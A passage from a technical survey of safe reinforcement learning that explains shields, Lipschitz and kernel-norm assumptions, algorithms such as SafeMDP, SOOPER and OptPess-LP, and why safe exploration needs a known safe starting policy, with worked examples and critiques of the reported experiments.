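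The other remedy is to assume that the designer knows the graph, meaning which transitions are possible. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds its intervals from a fixed set of old data, gives each transition either an interval or a probability of exactly zero. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also separates possible from impossible transitions, because its intervals exclude zero by definition. If a transition that can occur is assigned probability zero, the guarantee fails, however good the intervals are.

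Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both remedies in three kinds of environment, with between 10 and 20,000 simulated samples for each state and action. Their shields met the required probability of safety wherever they could build one. On a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the intervals too wide to build any shield. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned a high reward, but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. The measured safety rates are rough, since each run had only 15 evaluation episodes. The samples also came from a simulator, where testing a dangerous action does no harm.

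### A bound on the error of a continuous model

With continuous states there are too many transitions to give each one an interval. Vignola and colleagues instead start from a nominal model, such as a simulator, and assume a known upper bound $B$ on how much the real dynamics differ from it. $B$ bounds a norm that measures the size of the error function as a whole.

The norm depends on a kernel, a function that scores how alike two situations are. A common kernel is

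$$k(z, z') = \exp\left(-\frac{d(z,z')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are combinations of state and action, $d$ is the distance between them and $\ell$ is a length scale that the designer chooses. The score is 1 for identical situations and nearly 0 for situations several length scales apart. The norm, called the RKHS norm after the "reproducing kernel Hilbert space" of functions it belongs to, is large if the function takes large values or differs a lot between situations that the kernel scores as alike.

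Suppose the simulator's error is $+0.5$ in one situation and $-0.5$ in another. The error function can have a norm of about 0.7 if the two situations are many length scales apart, but it must have a norm of at least 10 if they are a tenth of a length scale apart. A designer who bounds the norm by $B = 2$ therefore allows the gradual change and excludes the abrupt one, and also assumes that the error never exceeds 2 in magnitude.

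The bound also limits how quickly the function can change. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points this out for common kernels, and for the kernel above the limit is $B/\ell$ per unit of distance. A kernel-norm bound is a stronger assumption than a limit on the rate of change. For example, the function $|x|$ never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance, but its kink gives it an infinite norm under the same kernel.

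After each episode, Vignola and colleagues use the data to narrow a band around the learned model, and the true dynamics lie inside the band with high probability. Finding the worst model in the band is intractable, so they draw many random models at the start, enough that at least one is probably close to the true dynamics everywhere, and require the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget on all of them. The number of models needed for the proof grows roughly like $\exp(n B^2/2)$ for $n$ state variables. With two variables, raising $B$ from 1 to 4 multiplies that number by about 3.3 million. They report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover such runs.

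In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its budget in every episode when the constraint applied to every sampled model. When the constraint applied only to the average model, the agent went over budget on both tasks.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot at present derive a valid norm bound $B$ from what they usually know about a machine. In experiments that tuned the settings of a simulated function under a safety limit, an invalid $B$ led to significant violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm from data. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop it and rely on two bounds that control engineers already use, one on the measurement noise and one on the function's rate of change.

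### How one measurement certifies its neighbours

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose the agent is safe in a state if a safety function $g$ is at least a threshold $h$ there. The agent has measured $g$ in one state and, allowing for measurement error, knows that the value is at least $l$. At distance $x$ the value is then at least $l - Lx$, so the agent can certify any state with

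$$l - Lx \ge h, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \le \frac{l-h}{L}.$$

With $l = 1.0$, $L = 2$ and $h = 0.6$, this certifies every state up to a distance of 0.2. If the true constant is 4, the value at a distance of 0.2 may be as low as $1.0 - 4 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, which is below the threshold, and only states within 0.1 are certain to be safe. On a flat surface, three quarters of the certified disc lies beyond 0.1. The next measurement might reveal the mistake, but the agent has to enter a possibly unsafe state to take it.

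An overestimate of $L$ keeps the certificates valid but slows exploration. With $L = 8$, the agent certifies only states within 0.05. If the states form a grid with a spacing of 0.1, no neighbour is that close, so exploration never starts.

Whether any $L$ exists depends on the safety function. The height of the floor under a robot vacuum drops abruptly at the top stair, so it has no $L$, and measurements on the landing don't reveal the drop. The distance to the stairs changes by at most one metre per metre travelled, so $L = 1$, but the vacuum needs a sensor that can measure that distance.

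### SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues turned this rule into an exploration algorithm called SafeMDP. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent knows exactly where each action leads. It doesn't know the safety function, but it can take noisy measurements of it in the states it visits. In their Mars rover example, driving left always moves the rover one square to the left, and the only unknown is whether the slope is too steep.

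The agent starts in a set $S_0$ of states known to be safe, since it could not otherwise certify its first step. It can travel between any two of them without leaving $S_0$. From the measurements so far, a Gaussian process gives each state an interval for its safety value. The algorithm intersects the new interval with all earlier ones, so the lower end $l_t(s)$ never falls. Let $\hat S_{t-1}$ be the set of states that the agent was allowed to visit before the latest update. The certified states are now

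$$S_t = \{s : l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h \text{ for some } s' \in \hat S_{t-1}\}.$$

A certified state can still be a trap, such as a flat patch at the bottom of a crater. The algorithm therefore lets the agent visit a state only if it meets two further conditions:

1. The agent can reach it in one step from $\hat S_{t-1}$.
2. From there, the agent can return to $\hat S_{t-1}$ through certified states.

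The states that pass form the new set $\hat S_t$. Each has an action that keeps the agent among certified states, so the algorithm establishes that a safe action exists as it runs. Like the criterion of Moldovan and Abbeel, the second condition also rules out harmless dead ends, such as the cliff car's last cell.

The agent next looks for states in $\hat S_t$ where a favourable measurement could certify something new as safe. It takes the shortest safe path to the one with the widest interval and measures there. It stops when no such states remain or all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

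The theorem assumes that the safety function is Lipschitz with a known constant $L$, that its squared kernel norm is at most a known $B$, and that the noise is bounded with mean zero. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is safe. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also found every state it could safely reach if it knew the safety function to within $\varepsilon$, and it has certified only states it could safely reach with perfect knowledge.

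The proof needs very wide intervals. Their half-width is $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can give about the safety function. With $t = 100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the half-width is at least 360 standard deviations. The constant margin that Turchetta and colleagues used in the rover experiment was about 1.4 standard deviations. They also certified states from the intervals alone and used $L$ only to choose where to measure.

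Comparing the variants shows what each condition contributes. A rover that ignored the need to return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that ignored the slope limit crossed the rim of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A third measured the most uncertain safe place without considering whether the measurement could certify new places as safe. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

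### A cheaper successor

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the structure of SafeMDP, including the known transitions and the safe starting set, but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance $\lambda$. Its method requires a known $L$ for the safety function and the reward, and a known limit on the size of typical noise, but not a kernel-norm bound.

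The average has two sources of error. The measurements come from neighbouring states, whose true values may differ by up to $L\lambda$, and they contain noise. If all $N$ nearby measurements have equal weight, the true value lies within

$$L\lambda + \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}$$

of the average, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$ this holds for every state at every time. In their test on a grid of 400 cells, $L$ was 0.08, $\lambda$ was 1, $\sigma$ was 0.04 and $\delta$ was 0.05. The margin is then 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. States that are only just safe may therefore stay uncertified forever.

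The safety proof is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. Suppose that all states certified so far are safe and that the intervals are correct. A new state $s$ enters the set only if some certified state $s'$ satisfies $l_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. Since $g(s')$ is at least $l_t(s')$ and $g(s)$ is at most $L\,d(s,s')$ below $g(s')$, it follows that $g(s) \ge h$. The agent moves only within this set, so it is always safe.

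Each update takes constant time because there are finitely many states and each measurement affects only those within $\lambda$. The algorithm stores three running sums per state. Once it has explored enough, it maximizes reward within the certified set. The guarantee on reward is weak. In this setting, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best possible discounted total is 100, and the theorem allows a loss of more than 16.

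Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain. Their algorithm explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. The difference in speed is convincing, but a single violation is little evidence of which method is safer. They reused $L = 0.08$ from the synthetic grid, so the theorem covers the Mars run only if the slopes there change that slowly. They report 1,979 certified states for their algorithm and 674 for SNO-MDP. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells, and the claimed threefold advantage is in doubt.

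### Smoothness without known transitions

Smoothness can also replace knowledge of the transitions. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the same action always has the same result in the same state, and that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The constants $L_s$ and $L_a$ limit how much the result can change with the state and the action. If action $a'$ in state $s'$ led to $s''$, then action $a$ in state $s$ must lead to a state within distance $L_s d(s,s') + L_a d(a,a')$ of $s''$. Each observation gives one such region, and the result must lie in all of them. An action is safe if the agent can return to its starting set from every state that remains possible.

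In one test environment, a robot jumps along a line with mud at either end, where it gets stuck. With $L_s = 3$, if a jump of 1 from position 3 lands at 4, the same jump from 3.1 must land between 3.7 and 4.3. A robot that chose its jumps at random got stuck within a few jumps, while the robots that took only certified jumps never did.

This guarantee has no failure probability $\delta$, because there is no randomness or noise to produce an unlucky sample. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent has to learn the constants while exploring. Both test environments had only one state variable, so the experiments don't show how well the method works in large state spaces.

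### An environment that stays the same

Every method that accumulates evidence assumes that old measurements still apply. SafeMDP relies on this when it intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones. As a result, a state it has certified as safe stays certified, even if a slope collapses after a rover has measured it.

Errors are harder to notice when old and new data are averaged together. Suppose the cliff car's brakes failed in 5 percent of the first 900 trials and, as they wore out, in 15 percent of the last 100. The pooled data contain 60 failures in 1,000 trials, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 5 to 8 percent and excludes the current rate of 15 percent. A shield built on this interval would compute a worst-case risk of about 0.6 percent from $(1,1)$, but the true risk is 2.25 percent.

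*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes nonstationary environments with a hidden variable, the context, which affects the transitions and changes over time. If the context changes faster than the agent can adapt, the agent may temporarily violate its safety constraints. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a constraint fixed at design time may itself become unsafe or needlessly strict as conditions change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) lists work that extends constrained learning to changing transitions, rewards and constraints.

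The difficulty is that the agent can't observe the context. If it could, the designer could add the context to the state, and the environment would again be an ordinary MDP. For the car, a brake-wear gauge would make this possible.

### Seeing the state

In a partially observable MDP, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a noisy position, instead of the state. It can still use the graph alone to track its belief support, the set of states it might be in. After each action, it lists every state that could follow from any state in the set, then removes those that could not have produced the new observation.

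A safe action in every state is not enough if the agent cannot tell which state it is in. If an alarm in the mine can mean either high water or methane, each state has a safe pump setting, but no setting is safe in both.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute a shield on belief supports, the sets of states the agent could be in. The shield allows an action only if, from every belief support that could follow, some policy still meets the requirement. If the requirement is only to avoid unsafe states, the designer's model only has to contain every real transition, as an abstraction does. Any policy that takes only allowed actions then avoids unsafe states, both during and after learning. Because such a shield may leave the agent with no allowed action, they also require that the agent can still reach a goal. This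 stronger requirement needs the exact transition graph, since a transition that doesn't exist in the real environment could make the goal seem reachable when it isn't. If the agent keeps trying every allowed action, it reaches the goal with probability 1, but the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

They tested agents in six grid worlds and averaged the number of violations over the worlds. An agent without a shield violated the requirement in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while an agent with one never did. Giving the agent the belief support without the shield helped it to learn but didn't make it safe. When they removed the shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent had 1,867 violations, compared with 27 when they phased it out gradually. The agent had evidently learned much of what the shield enforced, but safety is guaranteed only while the shield is active.

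The number of belief supports grows exponentially with the number of states. The cliff car's 24 road states give 16.8 million. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the environment into overlapping parts, computes a shield for each, and allows an action only if all the shields allow it. In a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds, while computing the partial shields took 1,605. Agents with either kind of shield had no violations, but during training those with partial shields succeeded in 75 percent of runs, compared with 90 percent for those with a single shield. The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger, but among those whose size it lists, the largest has 10,368 states with a single shield and 49,235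 with partial shields, a factor of about five.

Real robots often have a milder form of the same problem. Vignola and colleagues' race car had delays in its controls and position tracking, so the latest measurement alone did not determine what would happen next. They gave the agent the five most recent measurements, 45 numbers in all, which only partly solved the problem.

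## Why learning safely needs a known safe starting policy

An agent has to take its first action before it has any data of its own. SafeMDP therefore starts from a set of states known to be safe, and many other methods start from a whole policy known to be safe. The agent needs this starting knowledge even though most environments have some safe policy, because without data it can't tell which policy that is.

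### A safe policy that nobody can identify

Suppose a machine has $n$ identical buttons. One is harmless, and pressing any other breaks the safety rule. There are $n$ possible environments, one for each position of the harmless button, and each has a safe policy. The learner knows everything except which environment it is in.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the learner presses button $i$ first. It has seen nothing yet, so these probabilities are the same in every environment. They add up to 1, so at least one of them is no greater than $1/n$. In the environment where that button is the harmless one, the first press breaks the rule with probability

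$$1 - p_i \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

A learner that always presses the same button first is certain to fail in $n-1$ of the environments. Choosing the first button uniformly at random is the best worst-case strategy, and it fails with probability $1 - 1/n$ in every environment. That is 95 percent with 20 buttons and 50 percent even with two, far above a $\delta$ of 0.05. Later learning can't reduce this probability because the failure happens on the first press.

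Each of these environments has a safe policy, but a guarantee requires a single policy that is safe in every environment the learner considers possible.

A prior model can provide a known safe starting policy by ruling out some possible environments. If a wiring diagram rules out every environment in which button 3 is harmful, pressing button 3 is safe. Simulators and recorded data can rule out environments in the same way. Under a smoothness assumption, pressing one button gives information about similar ones, but this helps only after the first press. If some failures are acceptable, the first press need not be safe. Pressing a button known to do nothing, like the emergency stops that some papers assume, is already a known safe policy.

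### An initial controller for an unknown system

For the one-dimensional system $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t$, Schiffer and Janson argue that no first action would be certain to be safe if $a$ and $b$ could be any numbers. Doing nothing ($u_t = 0$) at position zero is an exception, because the expected next position is zero whatever $a$ and $b$ are. But the noise soon moves the agent away from zero, and at any other position every action is unsafe for some values of $a$ and $b$.

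Whether a known range for $a$ and $b$ is enough depends on its width. Take the earlier limits of $-5$ and $5$, with noise that never exceeds 4, so that the agent has to aim within 1 of zero. The first disturbance moves it to 4. If $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.92 and 1.08, the action $u = -4$ is safe, because the expected next position is $4(a - b)$, which is at most 0.64 from zero. If they lie between 0.85 and 1.15, the agent needs $u \le -4.24$ if $a = 1.15$ and $b = 0.85$, but $u \ge -3.83$ if the values are swapped. No action satisfies both, even though for any particular $a$ and $b$ the action $u = -4a/b$ is safe because it makes the expected next position zero.

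Schiffer and Janson therefore assume that the learner knows an initial controller. In a run of $T$ steps, this controller must keep the expected next position at least $b/\log T$ inside each limit, starting from any position that the noise is at all likely to produce. This margin shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so the assumption is nearly the same as assuming that the learner can identify some safe controller. They write that safe learning is "clearly impossible" without one.

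In an appendix they split the assumption into two parts. The first is that some controller is safe for all plausible values of $a$ and $b$, and the second is that the learner knows such a controller. The second part is mostly a matter of computation, because a learner that knows the plausible values could, with enough computing time, search for the controller without taking any actions.

In their simpler algorithm, the initial controller runs for a warm-up of roughly $T^{2/3}$ steps, or 10,000 steps in a run of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent adds a small random change to each action. If it always chose $u = -kx$, it could learn only $a - bk$ from the data, but the random changes let it estimate $a$ and $b$ separately. It then switches to a controller with a better reward and updates the estimates as data accumulate.

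### Practising where a mistake does no harm

A learner may know some safe actions without knowing a policy for the whole environment. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, give the agent an initial set of safe state-action pairs in a finite MDP. These actions never lead out of the set, and the agent can travel between any two states in it. They also note that without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

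The agent uses analogies to expand the set. For example, a tightrope walker practises on a wire a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The designer supplies a function that matches the possible results of one action with those of another, and a limit $\Delta$ on the total difference between the two sets of probabilities.

A delivery robot on a loading platform needs to know what happens when it drives forward one tile from the edge. If the floor is nearly the same everywhere, the robot can find out in the middle of the platform. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 5 percent, and transition probabilities at the edge and in the middle differ by at most $\Delta$ = 2 percentage points. If the robot can slide two tiles near the edge, it will also do so at least 3 percent of the time in the middle, so enough practice there will reveal the slide.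 If the tiles near the edge are wet and the designer doesn't know it, the analogy between the two places is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

Like SafeMDP, the algorithm adds an action only after establishing a way back to the safe set. To prove that the agent eventually does nearly as well as the best safe policy, Roderick and colleagues also assume that every step of such a return path resembles something the agent can already practise safely. This is a strong assumption, because if one necessary action resembles nothing the agent can practise safely, the agent stays safe but may never reach the best safe policy.

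### SOOPER: a starting policy as a fallback

Wendl and colleagues keep the starting policy, which they call the prior policy, in reserve throughout learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, requires a prior that stays within the cost budget under every model the designer considers plausible. They also assume that the prior incurs no more cost from any state than the best safe policy would. This second condition is demanding because the prior may have to take over in states it would never have reached by itself.

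At each step of an episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds up the discounted cost $c_{<t}$ that the agent has spent so far.
2. It takes the action that the newly learned policy proposes and estimates the cost of that action followed by the prior policy for the rest of the episode. The estimate is pessimistic, because it includes an extra charge wherever the learned model is uncertain.
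3. If the sum is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action.

The test in the third step is

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \Big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda \|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\Big)\right],$$

where the sum starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and continues with the prior $\hat\pi$. The discount factor is $\gamma$, $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty in episode $n$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts.

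Suppose the cost budget is 25 and discounting is negligible. A car has accumulated a cost of 8 when the new policy proposes a tight turn. The model predicts a further cost of 10 and adds a penalty of 4 for uncertainty. The total is 22, so the car turns. A few steps later the accumulated cost is 11, and for the next proposal the predicted cost is 10 and the penalty is 5. The total of 26 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. In a later episode the car has driven this stretch before and the penalty has fallen to 1, so the same proposal is allowed, with a total of 22. Better data therefore let the new policy make more of the decisions under the same budget.

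Without randomness and with one starting state, the rule is safe because every action that passes the test leaves enough budget for the prior to finish the episode. With randomness, the rule doesn't ensure the theorem's guarantee that the average cost over all episodes stays within the budget. Suppose half of the episodes start on ice, where even the best policy costs 48, and half on dry ground, where the prior costs nothing. The prior's average is 24, within the budget of 25. On ice the test fails at once, the prior takes over, and the episode costs 48. On dry ground the new policy may incur a cost of almost 25, so the average can approach 36.5. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this problem by dividing one budget among all the possible next states.

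The value of $\lambda$ in the proof is also very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, it is nearly 6,000 times the highest cost of a single step. An agent with that setting would use the prior for almost every decision until its model was extremely accurate. In the experiments, $\lambda$ is tuned instead. On a cart-pole task, higher values kept the agent within budget more reliably but reduced its reward.

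The new policy trains on episodes simulated in the model. Each episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the takeover only where it can do better than the prior. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule, the policy kept incurring high costs on two tasks because its training did not account for the prior stepping in.

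SOOPER stayed within budget on all five simulated tasks it was tested on, with priors trained under different physics, such as another pole length or weaker motors. Where a competing method also stayed within budget, SOOPER's reward was as good or better. It also stayed within budget when every action had a random error of up to a quarter of full power.

SOOPER steered a real remote-controlled car 60 times a second towards a goal behind three tyres. Starting with a prior policy from a physics simulator, it ended with about twice that policy's reward and stayed within its limit in tests with five random seeds. In a second test, the prior came from 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while staying within the limit.

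### One policy that is safe under every plausible model

The sampling-based method of Vignola and colleagues has no fallback during an episode, so each policy it runs must be safe by itself under all the models the algorithm has sampled. The researchers call safe exploration without prior knowledge ill-posed, and assume that at least one policy stays below the budget, by some margin, under every model in an initial set.

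The learner knows the set of models, so it can search for this policy by computation alone and does not need to be given it. This assumption fails for the $n$ buttons, because no single button is harmless in all the environments.

If the kernel scores identical situations as 1, the initial set contains every model whose predictions stay within the norm bound $B$ of the simulator's. If $B$ is 10 centimetres, in one of these models a parked car creeps forward 10 centimetres at every step, or 10 metres in 100 steps. Under that model, a car that can't reverse has no safe policy near a cliff, even if the real car never creeps.

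The algorithm permits only policies that are safe on every sampled model. In each episode it considers the permitted policies that visit situations uncertain enough to be informative, and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. After the episode, it adjusts any sampled model that the new data rule out. A policy that was safe under the whole initial set of models therefore remains permitted. When no permitted policy is informative enough, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the best permitted policy. The problem with icy and dry starts doesn't arise because the budget applies to the expected cost of the whole policy.

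The guarantee on reward covers only policies that the learner could reach from the initial ones through a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose the starting policy passes an obstacle on the left and a shorter route passes on the right. If every policy in between hits the obstacle, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the shorter route.

In the tests with Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues sampled 30 models. The pendulum needed no previously recorded data, but the cart-pole did, because without it no policy was certain to be safe at the start. For larger tasks, they used five neural networks. On five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, the method stayed within budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER.

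For the real car, the engineers first recorded 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds. The limit on kinetic energy lost in collisions was 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that considered only the average of the five networks lost more energy in collisions. The published curves average over the three seeds, so one bad run could be hard to see. The experiment is good evidence that the method can improve a safe policy, but the engineers already had that policy when they collected the data.

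### Where starting policies come from

A simulator is the most convenient source of a safe starting policy, because failures in simulation do no harm. To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Wendl and colleagues trained their priors on many simulators with varied physics and added a safety penalty wherever the simulators disagreed about the next state.

A starting policy can be trained on recorded data instead of in a simulator, but some policy had to produce that data. Either a modest safe policy already existed, or the failures happened while the data was being recorded. For one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues trained a prior policy on two million recorded transitions, with penalties for straying outside the data. It stayed within the safety budget while still earning some reward.

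A hand-built controller is easier to check than a trained policy. For a simulated robot in an obstacle course, it only needs to stop the robot. Wendl and colleagues compared a braking controller with a policy already trained to reach a goal of radius 0.3, using each as the fallback while the robot learned a new task with a goal half that size. With the braking controller, the robot stayed within its cost limit but learned more slowly than with the trained policy. With either fallback, agents that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A good starting policy therefore also helps the agent learn the task, by taking it to places where it can earn reward.

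Human demonstrations are expensive, and a method can be useless without enough of them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) trained agents on camera images from three simple navigation tasks. The agents learned a safe set, the region from which they expected to reach the goal, and explored only near it. This requires demonstrations that reach the goal. To learn where the limits are, the agents also need demonstrations that deliberately break the safety rule, which on a real robot means crashing it.

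With fewer than 125 demonstrations on one task, or fewer than 50 on another, the agent earned no reward. On the third task, it never learned reliably with any number of demonstrations. The cause was a feedback loop in which a weak policy often missed the goal, each miss shrank the learned safe set, and a smaller set left less room to explore. After 50 updates the set was practically empty, and the agent was safe but remained at its starting point.

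As a remedy, Quessy and colleagues propose optimistic forgetting, which deletes the latest 25 episodes from the training data if the agent did badly in them. With it, 25 demonstrations were enough for the first task, and the third became learnable with 125. But deleting bad episodes also deletes any rule violations recorded in them, so the agent loses some of its evidence about where the dangers are. The experiments measured whether agents reached the goal and don't certify that the enlarged set is safe.

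### Keeping later updates safe

Further training can make a safe policy unsafe, because a neural network that learns a new task may forget how to behave safely on the old one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this by certifying a region of networks around the safe one before the new training begins.

The designer first labels as unsafe every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The method then looks for a box around the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, such that every network in the box ranks an unlabelled action highest in every state where some action is labelled unsafe. To check infinitely many networks at once, the method passes intervals through the network instead of single numbers, which bounds the outputs of every network in the box.

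The test it applies is sufficient but not necessary for the most probable action to be safe. If a state has $M$ unlabelled actions, their probabilities must add up to more than $M/(M+1)$. The most probable of them then has a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while the unsafe actions together have less than $1/(M+1)$, so the most probable action overall is safe. A policy that gives the only safe action a probability of 0.25 and each of four unsafe actions 0.1875 fails the test, which requires more than 0.5, even though its most probable action is safe.

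Training on the new task can then use any method based on small parameter changes. After each change, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The theorem assumes finite states and actions, a safe action in every state, and a starting policy that passes the test. If the starting policy fails the test, the box is empty and the algorithm stops. The theorem doesn't apply to the cliff car, which has no safe action at $(0,2)$.

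Anisimov and colleagues tried this on a small grid of ice with holes, using ten random seeds. The agent learned one layout, then another with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, only 10 percent of runs were still safe on the first layout. A common method against forgetting, which penalizes changes to important parameters, kept 60 percent safe, and the certified box kept all of them safe. All three methods solved the new layout perfectly. On larger grids, the certified box still kept every run safe on the old layout, but at 8 by 8 cells the reward on the new one fell slightly.

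The certificate covers only the old task, so the agent can fall through the ice while learning the new layout. The certificate also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action, whereas an agent in training usually samples actions according to their probabilities. And the box may contain no policy that does the new task well, particularly in deep networks, where the interval limits become loose.

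### Starting without a safe policy

A designer who can tolerate some failures needs no safe starting policy. In the $n$-button example, a learner that tries the buttons in random order and never repeats one fails at most $n - 1$ times, and $(n-1)/2$ times on average. No strategy has a lower average over the $n$ environments. With 20 buttons, the learner fails an average of 9.5 times before it finds the harmless one.

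The number of failures grows quickly when safety depends on a sequence of choices. Suppose an episode consists of four choices with ten options each, and only one option is safe each time. If the agent can see which choice went wrong, it needs at most 36 failures to find the safe sequence. If it learns only at the end that some choice was wrong, it may need 9,999. A limit on failures is realistic only if the agent can observe each failure and trace it to its cause, and the system survives.

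Many constrained-MDP algorithms can start with an unsafe policy and recover, but they don't guarantee safety in the episodes in between. CRPO, one of the methods that Wendl and colleagues used for comparison, improves the reward while the estimated cost is within budget and otherwise takes steps that only reduce the cost. Bounds like that of Zhou and colleagues limit only the total violation over all episodes. This is acceptable for a program that occasionally overspends an advertising budget, since it can spend less the next day, but not for a robot beside a staircase, which a single fall could destroy.

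## How much margin the initial policy needs

A starting policy can be safe and still leave the learner no room to improve on it. Theorems for constrained MDPs therefore usually assume a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the budget. This assumption is called Slater's condition in optimization theory. The safety margin, the budget minus the policy's expected cost, limits how much the learner can experiment.

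### Mixing in an untested policy

Suppose an episode has 20 steps that cost at most 1 each, the budget is 10, and the starting policy costs 8 on average. The learner wants to try a new policy that it knows nothing about, so it has to allow for a cost of 20. If it picks the new policy at random in a share $x$ of episodes and runs the starting policy in the rest, its expected cost is at most $20x + 8(1-x)$. This stays within the budget if

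$$x \le \frac{10-8}{20-8} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

If the starting policy has a cost of 9, the share falls to one in eleven, and at 9.9 it falls to about one in a hundred. At 10 it is zero, so the learner can only collect data from the starting policy. Unless those data happen to reveal a lower-cost way to act, it can never try anything else.

Stradi and colleagues built the S-OPS algorithm on this rule. In the example, it first runs the known policy with probability 5/6. As data accumulate, it replaces the worst case of 20 with an upper bound on the new policy's cost. Once that bound falls to 12, S-OPS can run the new policy in half of the episodes, since $(10-8)/(12-8) = 1/2$. Once the bound falls to 10, it can run the new policy in all of them. As in the method of Li and colleagues, the budget holds only on average over the random choice of policy.

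### OptPess-LP

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the margin differently. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. The learner knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost $c_0$, but not the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. In each episode it does the following:

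1. It computes the average reward, the average cost and the frequency of each next state for every action it has tried, separately for each state and each step of the episode.
2. It adds a surcharge to every average cost.
3. It computes the starting policy's cost with these surcharges. If the result is at least $(d + c_0)/2$, halfway between the policy's true cost and the budget $d$, it runs the starting policy again.
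4. Otherwise it considers every policy whose cost with surcharges is at most $d$, and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The surcharge for an action that the learner has tried $N$ times is

$$(1 + H|S|)\,\beta, \qquad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(16|S|^2|A|HK/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $K$ the number of episodes. The 1 covers the error in the average cost. The term $H|S|$ covers the error in the transition probabilities, since each of the $|S|$ probabilities may be off by $\beta$ and the next state can change the remaining cost by at most $H$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy therefore costs more than its estimate with surcharges. A policy that passes the test in the fourth step is within budget, and the starting policy is safe by assumption, so the algorithm never violates the constraint.

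The fourth step is a linear programme like the one for a known constrained MDP, but with separate unknowns for each time step of the episode.

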